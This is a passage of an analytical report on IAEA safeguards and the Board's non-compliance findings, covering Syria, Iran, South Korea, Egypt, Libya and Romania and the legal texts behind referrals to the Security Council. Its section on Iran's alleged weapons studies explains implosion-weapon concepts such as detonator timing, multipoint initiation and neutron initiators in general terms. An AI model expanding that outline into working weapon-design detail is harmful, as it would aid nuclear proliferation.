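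These discoveries largely answer Abushady's objections. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had made roughly enough fuel for one full load. Inspectors verified the uranium themselves, and although the new government had a motive to blame its predecessor, it could hardly have faked tonnes of reactor fuel. News agencies differ on how firmly the IAEA concluded that the building was a reactor. Zappei quotes a reference to a "nuclear reactor under construction", while *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the report confirmed that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

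The discoveries are weaker evidence of why Assad's government wanted the reactor. Grossi said its design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026) reports that inspectors also visited places intended for reprocessing, which makes the American doubts of 2008 look weaker now. On 9 September the Board ended the finding of non-compliance without a dissenting vote and asked Grossi to keep reporting on the remaining work.

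The intelligence about the reactor was right, and so were some outside estimates. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Syria might be hiding as much as 50 tonnes of uranium metal. But nobody outside Syria had publicly identified where it was, and satellites were poorly suited to finding it because uranium is so dense. Even 73 tonnes of solid metal would take up less than four cubic metres, about the size of the back of a small van.

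## When does a reporting failure amount to non-compliance?

Syria hid a reactor and tonnes of uranium, and the Board found it in non-compliance. South Korea and Egypt also failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but the Board made no such finding about either. The legal texts do not specify which reporting failures amount to non-compliance. The word does not appear in the NPT or in the model safeguards agreement, and neither the Board nor the IAEA's General Conference has ever agreed on a definition.

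### The duty to report

The main rule, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, is older than the NPT. As Findlay explains, its drafters had in mind projects in which the IAEA assists member states, but governments now apply it to all safeguards agreements. It requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Once the Board finds non-compliance, it "shall" demand a remedy and report the matter to the Security Council, among others.

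Under paragraph 18 of the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, the Board can also demand "essential and urgent" action from a state, as it did with North Korea.

Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material that should be under safeguards. The Board "may" then make the reports described in Article XII.C, but it must first consider how much assurance the safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

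The Statute contains a separate route to the Security Council. Article III.B.4 directs the IAEA to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, and does not mention non-compliance. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when suspicion is strong but the evidence is not conclusive.

### Why the Board does not need proof of diversion

The wording of paragraph 19 was deliberate, according to John Carlson's *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"* (2022). Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, relies on a 1984 history of the negotiations by American participants. These participants were not neutral, but people from other delegations checked their account. The IAEA's own records of the talks are not available.

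The committee that negotiated the model agreement thought it unlikely that the IAEA could ever prove diversion. Inspectors would probably never find a bomb, only signs of work that might lead to one. The negotiators therefore wanted the Board to be able to act, in the history's words, "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance".

Requiring proof would also have rewarded obstruction. Suppose a state cannot account for 10 kg of plutonium and says it went into a waste tank. If the state then refuses to let inspectors sample the tank, its refusal prevents them from proving any diversion. Under paragraph 19, that refusal strengthens the case for a report, because the state had an opportunity to reassure the Board and did not take it.

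The history records that some governments wanted protection against the Board using this power over "trivial" issues that did not concern diversion. The opportunity to provide reassurance was partly meant to give them that protection.

When the IAEA cannot verify, the state is not always at fault. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Both countries had agreements covering only particular plants, and changes in fuel supply had made those safeguards inadequate. The Director General said he was not reporting a breach, and both governments later accepted additional measures. The IAEA faces a similar problem today with nuclear material in Ukraine that it cannot access. If paragraph 19 obliged the Board to report every such gap, the Board would have to report governments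 that are doing all they can to help.

### A violation or a material breach?

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines non-compliance as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement" (quoted in Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). A late inventory report is a violation, so under this definition Article XII.C would require the Board to inform the Security Council of it, but the Board has never worked that way.

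Carlson avoids this result by reading non-compliance as a *material* breach, which in the law of treaties means violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. He argues that Article XII.C must mean a breach of this kind, because only a serious breach would deserve the attention of a body responsible for international peace and security.

Carlson argues that diversion is always non-compliance. So is refusing to cooperate, if it prevents the IAEA from doing its job, whether or not the state is hiding anything. A failure to declare material or activities is harder to classify. Carlson presumes that it may be part of a plan to divert, so the state must show otherwise. He says the Board should then consider the type and quantity of material, how it could contribute to making a weapon, and whether there are signs of weapons research. Poor training, a misunderstanding or a weak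 national regulator might explain a minor failure, but an undeclared enrichment plant would usually be too serious to explain this way.

This reading fits the texts better than the glossary does, but the Board has not always followed it. In 2009 Iran disclosed that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow. The Board called the late notification "inconsistent with" Iran's subsidiary arrangements, the technical annex to its safeguards agreement, but made no new finding of non-compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The plant was unfinished and Iran was already under sanctions, so a second finding would have changed little. Even so, Carlson lists an undeclared enrichment plant as an example of a failure that points to diversion.

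The glossary's broader definition does not settle every case either. Earlier in 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser said that Iran's refusal to provide design information for two reactors was inconsistent with the same annex, but found it "difficult to conclude" that the refusal in itself breached the safeguards agreement. A state can therefore fail to provide information it owes without clearly violating the agreement.

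Findlay uses "non-compliance" for any breach, large or small, and doubts that a more careful definition would help. He thinks governments would argue over its interpretation as soon as a real case arose, and that the Board needs room to treat ambiguous cases differently from blatant ones. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Goldschmidt instead calls for a clear technical and legal basis for reporting, which would remove the inconsistencies that he says Iran exploited. He finds it "hard to believe" that the meaning of "non-compliance" was still uncertain after more than 35 years.

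Both have a point, and their aims can be reconciled. The Board could keep its freedom to judge each case and still explain why one failure amounted to non-compliance and a similar one did not. Governments would then have to justify treating similar cases differently.

### The six states reported to the Security Council

The Board reported six states to the Security Council between 1991 and 2011. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

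| State and finding | Main breach | Grounds for the finding | Vote | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Secret weapons programme with undeclared material | Failure to place all nuclear material under safeguards | 31–1–3 | Reported to a Council that had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| Romania, June 1992 | Undeclared separation of plutonium in 1985 | The new government's disclosure, confirmed by inspectors | No vote | Reported for information |
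| North Korea, April 1993 | Refusal of a special inspection | Non-compliance, and inability to verify that there was no diversion | 28–2–4 | Reported; sanctions followed only after the 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya, March 2004 | Undeclared enrichment work over more than a decade | Past failures to meet the agreement's requirements | No vote | Reported for information; the Council welcomed Libya's disarmament |
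| Iran, September 2005 | Undeclared material, enrichment and conversion | "Many failures and breaches" before October 2003 | 22–1–12 | Reported in February 2006; sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Undeclared reactor | Failure to declare the reactor and its design | 17–6–11 | Reported; no action by the Council |

All six fit the glossary's definition. Five fit Carlson's fairly easily, because they involved a hidden weapons programme, undeclared enrichment, an undeclared reactor or a refusal that blocked verification.

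Romania's case is hard to reconcile with Carlson's reading. The plutonium weighed about 100 milligrams, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Board that safeguards were not designed to detect such small amounts, but that this did not free states from "scrupulously observing" their agreements. He treated the size of the breach as irrelevant to the duty to report it. One could defend Carlson's reading by arguing that secretly separating any amount of plutonium is serious. But the Board's behaviour suggests that it reported Romania because doing so was easy, since the government that had broken the rules was gone and its successor had asked for the inspection. ElBaradei later wrote that the new leaders wanted to discredit the old regime further.

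Libya's violations were far more serious. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced he was giving up his weapons programmes. Libya then told the IAEA that it had worked on enrichment for more than ten years and had obtained documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. American and British specialists had already visited more than ten sites without telling the agency. ElBaradei objected when he learned that the two governments planned to remove the equipment. In January 2004 the governments agreed to let inspectors finish measuring and sampling first, and the material sent to the United States stayed under IAEA seal.

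The Director General's report that February said Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply". The Board called this non-compliance, praised Libya for correcting it and reported the case "for information purposes only". With the recent invasion of Iraq in mind, Libya wanted to be sure that no government would use the report as grounds for an attack. Other governments hoped mild treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate.

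The phrase could not bind the Security Council, which decides for itself whether something threatens the peace. But the Council's permanent members also sat on the Board, so the Board had good reason to expect them to respect it. In September 2008 the Secretariat told the Board that the issues it had reported were no longer outstanding, and the Board agreed. Libya received praise even though it had owned centrifuges and weapon designs, which shows that a state's conduct after discovery can matter more to the outcome than how serious the breach was.

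Findlay sees growing politicisation in the Board's votes, because support for a non-compliance finding fell from 31 states over Iraq to 17 over Syria. The trend is real, but it is weaker evidence of politicisation than he suggests. It rests on four votes and leaves out Libya, where no state called for a vote in 2004. The evidence against Iraq was also stronger. Iraq had just lost a war and inspectors were uncovering its programme, whereas the Syrian building was gone and the Secretariat could say only that it was "very likely" a reactor.

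### Iran, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei asked for an explanation the next month, and Iran agreed to a visit in October, but it did not take place until late February 2003. Iran then acknowledged that Natanz was an enrichment plant and Arak a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride without declaring it.

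Iran's undeclared nuclear material and its experiments with that material gave the Board a firmer case for non-compliance than its failure to report a new plant earlier, even though the plant was the most alarming discovery. Iran argued that it had to provide the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Most states had by then accepted a newer rule, which requires the information as soon as a government decides to build, but Iran agreed to it only in 2003.

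ElBaradei's first written report, in June 2003, listed Iran's failures to report material, facilities and activities. The United States wanted him to call this non-compliance, so that the Board would have to inform the Security Council. He replied that verification was "work in progress". In October he went to Tehran, where Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of Iran's National Security Council, promised full disclosure. Rouhani was also negotiating with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and in a deal with them that month Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply an Additional Protocol.

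The Director General's report of 10 November 2003 said Iran had concealed many activities, with "resultant breaches of its obligation to comply". It added that there was no evidence "to date" linking these activities to a weapons programme. American officials were furious about this statement, and their representative accused the agency of dismissing facts its own investigation had revealed. The statement did not decide anything legally, because the Board can find non-compliance without evidence of a weapons programme.

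The Secretariat decided that its reports need not use the word "non-compliance" after the IAEA's lawyers advised that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. ElBaradei later said he had avoided the word so as not to prejudice the Board. His defenders told Findlay that he also wanted to give diplomacy time and prevent a military attack. Australia's delegation argued that avoiding the word was itself a political choice. The lawyers' advice partly supports that criticism, because if the terms were equivalent, the only reason to prefer one was its effect on the governments reading the report.

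On 26 November the Board adopted the Director General's language and deplored Iran's past breaches, but it avoided a finding of non-compliance for another 22 months. During 2004 the Secretariat reported that Iran had left out details of its centrifuge research, but also that it was correcting earlier breaches. In June the Board criticised Iran's cooperation, and in September it hinted at stronger action.

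Iran then signed a second agreement with the three European governments in November 2004, just before the Board met. Iran suspended enrichment again, with the suspension defined more carefully, and the governments promised in return not to support a report to the Security Council. The Board welcomed the deal. Iran and the three governments had bargained over a report that Article XII.C makes compulsory after a finding of non-compliance.

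The arrangement collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005. Iran resumed uranium conversion in August. The Director General's next report, in early September, described Iran's full transparency as "indispensable and overdue", but most of the breaches it listed were already known.

The European governments nevertheless proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia objected, so the Europeans dropped the immediate report but kept the finding of non-compliance. On 24 September 2005 the Board decided that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance "in the context of Article XII.C". It also declared, in the language of Article III.B.4, that Iran's activities raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board postponed deciding when to make the report and what it would contain.

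In the meantime, the Board urged Iran to suspend enrichment again, reconsider its heavy-water reactor, ratify the Additional Protocol and give inspectors wider access to people, documents and workshops. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran had no international legal obligation to take these steps. Iran could therefore argue, with some justification, that the Board was punishing it for ending voluntary measures. The Board would answer that a state that had concealed so much needed to do more than the legal minimum to restore confidence.

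In November the Board waited again, because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran through a joint venture in Russia. Iran rejected the offer, and in January 2006 it began removing IAEA seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz and elsewhere. On 4 February the Board voted 27–3, with five abstentions, to have the Director General report the case to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost access they had used since 2003. In July the Council demanded that Iran halt enrichment, and in December it imposed its first sanctions.

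### May the Board find non-compliance and wait?

The Board decided to report Iran 133 days after finding it in non-compliance. For Iraq and North Korea, it had done both in the same resolution.

Those who defend the delay can point to the word "may" in paragraph 19. Findlay reads the model agreement as giving the Board more flexibility than the Statute does. Carlson replies that "may" only confirms the Board's power to report when it cannot prove diversion, and that it does not let the Board find non-compliance without reporting it.

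Carlson's argument is stronger in Iran's case, because the Board based its 2005 finding on Article XII.C, which uses the word "shall". North Korea's case also supports him. In 1993 the Board cited both Article XII.C and paragraph 19 as *requiring* it to report, though Findlay suspects it was just covering every legal basis.

But Article XII.C sets no deadline for the Board's report. The word "forthwith" applies only to the state's correction of its non-compliance. A pause of a few months to let the state respond is therefore defensible, especially as paragraph 19 supports giving it a chance to provide reassurance. An indefinite pause would make the report optional, although Article XII.C says the Board "shall" make it.

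The delay in Iran's case had mixed results. In autumn 2005 Iran handed over more documents, including 15 pages on casting and machining uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. The delay may also have helped increase support from 22 states to 27. But Iran used the same period to prepare to resume work on its centrifuges.

The longer postponement came before the finding, and Article XII.C did not prevent it because the duty to report covers only non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred". Between November 2003 and September 2005 the Board acknowledged breaches but made no finding, so it had no clear duty to report. A majority can therefore keep a case away from the Security Council without delaying a report, by describing the failures in detail but not calling them non-compliance.

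## Why were South Korea and Egypt not reported to the Security Council?

The Board considered two other cases while a finding on Iran was pending. In November 2004 it discussed undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments in South Korea, and in early 2005 it discussed undeclared material and experiments in Egypt. It criticised both countries but found neither in non-compliance, so it had no duty to report them to the Security Council.

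### What South Korea had left out

ElBaradei's November 2004 report to the IAEA Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, describes four kinds of undeclared work, much of it at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

| Activity | Material involved | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide, which yielded a very small amount enriched to 0.72% | It asked South Korea about published information |
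| Plutonium separation, 1981–1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in irradiated fuel | Environmental samples |
| Conversion to metal, 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | Partly through inspections in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium, 10.2% on average and up to 77% | South Korea declared it |

In the laser experiments, scientists vaporised uranium metal and used light tuned to uranium-235 to separate out those atoms. The 200 mg of uranium they produced contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

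The plutonium came from a small fuel assembly that spent 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul. About 98% of it was plutonium-239, the isotope most useful for weapons, but the 0.7 g was about 1/11,000 of a significant quantity. South Korea estimated that less than 40 mg ended up in the solution its scientists analysed. The IAEA judged the scientists' equipment rudimentary, though capable of recovering small amounts of pure plutonium.

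South Korea had also submitted false accounts. Its inventory list of 31 May 1982 placed the assembly in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. The next year, South Korea reported that the assembly had been discarded and had never been irradiated.

### How the experiments came to light

In November 1997, samples from shielded cells at the Seoul reactor contained two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium. The IAEA treated the result cautiously because sampling in such cells was still new. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004, more than six years after the first result.

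The IAEA had also been trying to see KAERI's laser laboratory in Daejeon. South Korea refused voluntary visits in December 2002 and April 2003. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors entered the laboratory the next month. South Korea would not let them take swipe samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol, and it still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. On 23 August it submitted the declaration and disclosed the enrichment.

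The government said it had learned of the laser experiments only that June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* also says that KAERI reported them to its ministry in late June, and suggests that KAERI thought they were small enough to conceal. The ministry may therefore have believed its own denials about the laser work. But the disclosure was only partly voluntary, because South Korea must have expected inspectors to ask again for swipe samples once they had the declaration.

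A team of inspectors arrived within a week, and two more missions followed in September and November. They interviewed scientists, examined records, took samples and sealed the main parts of the dismantled laser equipment. Preliminary results confirmed an average enrichment of about 10%.

Some questions were still open when ElBaradei reported on 11 November. South Korea had no operating records for the plutonium experiment, and the IAEA wanted to know whether anyone had used the results. The agency could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories no longer existed. Uranium said to come from a Korean coal mine had turned out to be depleted, which natural ore cannot be.

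On 26 November, without waiting for answers, the Board agreed on a conclusion read by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, instead of adopting a resolution. According to the text published by the IAEA (2004), the Board found South Korea's failure to report these activities "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities "have not been significant" and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective actions, and said the case showed that the Additional Protocol was useful.

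The protocol helped, since it gave inspectors access to a laboratory that South Korea had twice closed to them, but environmental samples had exposed the plutonium work without it. The Secretariat continued its inquiry and drew the broader conclusion for South Korea for 2007.

### Egypt's unreported uranium

The Egyptian inquiry began when safeguards staff read papers in which current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority described undeclared work. The IAEA raised the matter in September 2004 and sent inspectors to the research centre at Inshas, near Cairo, in October. ElBaradei reported to the Board on 14 February 2005.

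Egypt had omitted 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and about 9.5 kg of thorium compounds from its first inventory. It had also failed to declare fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, some of which its scientists had dissolved in experiments. Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures "Matter of Concern"* adds that Egypt irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003. Its scientists dissolved the irradiated material, a step towards separating plutonium, but did not extract any plutonium.

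Egypt's declarations also omitted two facilities. In the late 1970s Egypt had hired a foreign company to build a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from irradiated fuel. It tested the plant in 1987 with undeclared material but never completed it. Egypt was also building a plant to produce radioisotopes, and should have told the IAEA about it in 1997.

Egypt blamed its failures on "differing interpretations" of its obligations. But Goldschmidt (2009) points out in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* that the country's Atomic Energy Authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in Egypt. ElBaradei's report left out this explanation. It makes poor administration a more likely cause, though Egypt was still responsible for the failures.

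ElBaradei called Egypt's reporting failures "a matter of concern", without the word "serious" that he had used about South Korea. As with South Korea, the Board adopted no resolution. Findlay reports that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, partly because he was standing for re-election, despite suspicions that he would be lenient because he was Egyptian. Findlay also reports that he was on poor terms with the Egyptian government.

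### The particles at Inshas

Egypt later found more material it had not reported, including items made of depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors' samples from Inshas contained particles of low- and high-enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles had entered the country with contaminated radioisotope containers.

The Secretariat did not report the uranium particles found in Egypt to the Board until May 2009, in its restricted annual report for 2008. It declared the issues raised in 2005 "no longer outstanding". According to The Irish Times' *UN agency looks at Egyptian uranium traces*, the Secretariat had no evidence contradicting Egypt's explanation of the particles but had not identified their source.

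Diplomats quoted in Trade Arabia's *Enriched uranium traces found in Egypt* put the enrichment above 20% but below weapons grade. Many older research reactors use fuel in that range, so an innocent source was plausible. In Daily News Egypt's *Uranium traces discovered in Egypt not unusual, says diplomat*, a diplomat said such findings were fairly common at nuclear sites. But similar particles in Iran had led the IAEA to take hundreds of samples and send the Board a series of reports.

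ElBaradei used the possibility of a report to the Board as leverage. After a senior IAEA official mentioned the particles at a conference, Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the agency of disclosing classified information and getting its facts wrong. In his memoirs, which Findlay cites, ElBaradei recalls telling the ambassador to withdraw the letter, or he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's incompetence. A conciliatory letter arrived within days, and the other governments on the Board did not get the account.

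The IAEA does not appear to have announced a resolution to the question of the particles. Late in 2010, Egypt Independent described a confidential report in which Egypt's nuclear agency worried that a long inquiry would put the country in the same group as Iran and Syria. The IAEA was still dissatisfied with Egypt's explanation. In November 2010, Heinonen, who had recently left the Secretariat, wrote that the matter was unresolved. Egypt had no Additional Protocol, so inspectors had fewer ways to pursue the question than in South Korea.

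### The defence and the charge of double standards

In the chair's conclusion, the Board defended its decision on South Korea on the grounds that the amounts were small, the government had corrected its reports, and the work had stopped. Carlson adds that both South Korea and Egypt showed signs of insufficient training, weak regulators and misunderstanding. On his reading, the Board could accept these as explanations that did not involve diversion.

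American officials disagreed about whether to report South Korea to the Security Council. Those responsible for Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that a report could help show that South Korea was not seeking weapons. Some suspected that he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. The American ambassador eventually told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. ElBaradei felt vindicated, because the United States had argued for automatic reporting in Iran's case.

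Critics of the decision disagree about which country the Board treated wrongly. Porter's *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues the Board was too harsh on Iran and gave South Korea "a free pass". He quotes David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, who thought enrichment close to bomb grade showed someone wanted the ability to make weapons. He also cites scientists recruited by the CIA, who reported a secret South Korean weapons programme in the mid-1970s. Porter thought the evidence against Iran was weaker.

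Albright's inference is possible, but 77% was the peak in a tiny sample, not the average. The CIA reports are a reason to look closely at South Korea's later work, but they cannot establish its purpose. Porter's comparison also omits that the Board based its finding against Iran on undeclared material and activities, not on documents about weapons.

Goldschmidt, who ran the Department of Safeguards at the time, thinks the Board was too lenient with South Korea and Egypt. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* he argues that both were clearly in non-compliance because they had failed to declare sensitive work over many years. He rejects the excuse that Egyptian scientists had published some of their work. If publication were enough, a state could publish a paper about a secret experiment and call its failure to declare the experiment an oversight.

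He also thinks politics influenced the Board. South Korea was taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so reporting it would have been embarrassing. The Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either, although Iran's violations were worse.

### Comparing them with Iran

| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 154 kg of metal, 200 mg enriched | 67 kg of tetrafluoride, 3 kg of metal, some 10% fuel | About 830 kg of compounds and metal used in experiments |
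| Duration | 1979 to 2000 | Before 1982 to 2003 | At least the 1990s to 2003 |
| Concealment | False accounts, denials, refused visits | No sign of a policy of concealment | False explanations, refused sampling, a renovated workshop |
| Cooperation | Active from August 2004 | Good, with some records missing | Uneven |
| Remaining capability | Dismantled experiments, continuing laser research | Research reactors, an unfinished pilot plant | A centrifuge plant under construction |
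| Relations with the United States | Ally | Ally | Adversary |

Neither quantity nor duration explains the different outcomes. Iran used more uranium than the others, but even 830 kg of these materials contained only about 7% of a significant quantity, if the uranium was all natural. The IAEA reported Romania to the Security Council in 1992 for 100 mg of plutonium. Iran, South Korea and Egypt all left work undeclared for years.

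Concealment distinguishes Iran's case more clearly from Egypt's than from South Korea's. South Korea denied the plutonium work and kept inspectors away from the laser laboratory. Iran did more to mislead inspectors, and about more of its programme, but this is a difference of degree.

The strongest technical reason for treating Iran differently was its enrichment plant at Natanz. South Korea had no such plant and was still developing lasers that could be suitable for enriching uranium. By June 2025, according to the IAEA estimate in Al-Monitor (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Board could not have known in 2005 that Iran would build up this stockpile, but it already had good reason to worry about the plant.

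Yet Natanz alone did not lead to a finding. The Board welcomed Iran's new suspension of enrichment at the same meeting where it closed its discussion of South Korea, and it found Iran in non-compliance only after that arrangement collapsed. Neither the main breaches nor Iran's hostility to Washington was new by then, so Iran's reduced cooperation probably decided the timing.

The effect of political alignment is much harder to isolate, because the two American allies had small programmes and cooperated, while the adversary had a large one and cooperated less. A fair test would need an ally that was building an undeclared enrichment plant, or an adversary with a few abandoned experiments and a cooperative government. South Korea's lobbying and Washington's worries about its ally are good evidence that politics entered the discussion, but they do not show that the Board would have reported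 South Korea if politics had played no part.

### What does disclosure earn?

The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council even though both had disclosed their violations, but it did so only for information. The IAEA also gave Syria's new authorities credit in 2026, praising their "transparency and cooperation", Murphy reported.

It is hard to tell how much of this leniency was a reward for disclosure. A government usually discloses a programme when it no longer wants it, or when inspectors are about to find it. Disclosure is therefore also evidence that the danger has passed, which would justify milder treatment even if the Board did not want to encourage other states to disclose.

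Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat South Korea and Egypt as it had treated Libya. The Board would acknowledge their non-compliance, commend their cooperation and report both cases to the Security Council for information only. He also wanted any special report by the Director General on a state to count as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise.

A report for information would have been the better choice for South Korea, and probably for Egypt. It would have matched the Romanian precedent and weakened Iran's complaint about inconsistency. South Korea feared being associated with Iran and North Korea, and other governments might have become less willing to disclose old experiments. But Libya's experience suggests that the harm from a report can be small. The United States lifted sanctions on Libya after the Board reported it, and Libya took a seat on the Security Council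 in 2008.

The Board discussed South Korea's and Egypt's failures, but Carlson notes that the Secretariat has resolved other, less serious cases of undeclared nuclear material without involving the Board. He does not name the states, and without their names or the amounts involved, outsiders cannot check whether the Secretariat was more likely to settle cases this way for allies of powerful governments.

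## How were the questions about weapons work in Iran handled from 2005 to 2015?

The Board based its 2005 finding against Iran on undeclared nuclear material and activities. That year, the IAEA learned of documents that appeared to describe work on a nuclear warhead. It questioned Iran about them for ten years, under a series of negotiated plans. In December 2015 the Board closed the matter, although Iran had never admitted that the work took place.

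### Where the allegations came from

A member state supplied the first documents, which reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), a November report to the Board, the documents consisted of more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, as well as videos. The IAEA called them the "alleged studies" documentation. They concerned a project to make "green salt" (a uranium compound), tests of high explosives, and the redesign of the nose of the Shahab 3 ballistic missile to hold a new payload.

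The documents linked this work to the AMAD Plan, a programme run by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh under Iran's defence ministry. Other information from member states indicated that senior officials had halted the plan in late 2003 because they worried about events in Iraq and the region. Staff then wrote up their results and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces.

Iran said the documents were forgeries and argued that electronic files are easy to manipulate. The IAEA questioned the documents' supplier about its forensic checks and sources, and compared the documents with information from more than ten states, including financial and travel records. It also conducted its own interviews, including one with a foreign explosives expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. He confirmed that he had been in Iran from about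 1996 to 2002, where his official job was to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

The IAEA thought the documents were unlikely to be forged because they were so numerous and complex. This argument is not strong on its own, because a government with its own weapons laboratories could invent a lot of convincing detail. The interviews are better evidence, since the supplier of the documents did not control what the witnesses said.

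### What the documents described

The IAEA concentrated on one kind of bomb, an implosion device with a core of high-enriched uranium. High explosives around the core squeeze it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction to grow. The pressure has to be nearly equal on all sides, and much of the alleged work was about achieving this.

Iran had developed exploding bridgewire detonators, in which a surge of current vaporises a thin wire. In 2008 it told the IAEA that it could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. This precision matters because a detonation wave travels through high explosive at roughly 8 km a second. If one detonator fires a microsecond late, the waves from the others have already travelled about 8 mm.

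A multipoint initiation system spreads the detonation over the whole surface of the explosive, so the shock wave converges on the core. According to a member state, Iran tried such a system on a hemispherical charge in 2003, using optical fibres and a high-speed camera to record how evenly it exploded. Weapon designers also run hydrodynamic tests, in which they replace the uranium with another dense metal, such as tungsten, and check how it compresses.

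A neutron initiator is a small capsule at the centre of a weapon's core. When the explosion crushes the capsule, it releases a burst of neutrons that starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Member states reported that Iran had worked on such capsules and might have tested them.

The missile studies, known as Project 111, examined how to fit a spherical payload into the Shahab 3's re-entry vehicle, the part that returns through the atmosphere to the target. Engineers modelled at least 14 successive designs. Other papers described a system to explode the payload in the air or on impact. The IAEA and outside experts compared possible payloads, including chemical weapons and a satellite, and concluded that only a nuclear one fitted all the evidence. At a meeting in May 2008, Iran agreed that the documents, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme, so the main dispute was whether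 the documents were genuine.

Most of this work requires no nuclear material, and a safeguards agreement obliges a state to declare only nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Iran also objected that answering would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles. The IAEA still had good reason to ask, because a state designing a nuclear warhead needs uranium for it. At first, the agency could not show Iran a connection between the green salt project and the missile studies, but it later saw documents that linked them. After the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council passed binding resolutions that required Iran to cooperate. The resolution of June 2010 demanded access to all sites, equipment, people and documents that the IAEA requested.

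### The 2007 work plan

In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "work plan" for settling questions about Iran's past. It covered seven subjects:

1. Iran's plutonium experiments
2. its acquisition of two types of centrifuge
3. uranium particles at a technical university
4. the 15-page document on uranium metal that Iran had received from the Khan network
5. experiments with polonium-210, which can be used in a neutron initiator
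6. the Gchine uranium mine
7. the alleged studies

The IAEA had to submit all its questions by 15 September, and Iran would answer them in stages. On the alleged studies, Iran promised only to look at the documents and give its assessment.

In the plan, the IAEA also confirmed that there were "no other remaining issues and ambiguities" about Iran's past nuclear activities, and agreed that safeguards would become routine once the plan had been carried out.

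A week after the agreement, Albright and Shire (2007) objected in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues* that closing files could prevent the agency from returning to a subject if new evidence appeared. They also pointed out that Iran had not promised access to the people, places and documents needed to check its answers. They expected the timetable to delay the process until late 2007 or early 2008.

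The IAEA had settled the first six subjects by February 2008. It found most of Iran's answers "consistent" or "not inconsistent" with its own information, and the Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that the answers had arrived on schedule or early. But the questions most closely related to making a weapon were still open.

*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* called the progress "obviously encouraging", though IAEA staff were still looking for corroboration. Between February and May the IAEA showed Iran information from the alleged studies. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations. The rest concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format, and dismissed the material on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game".

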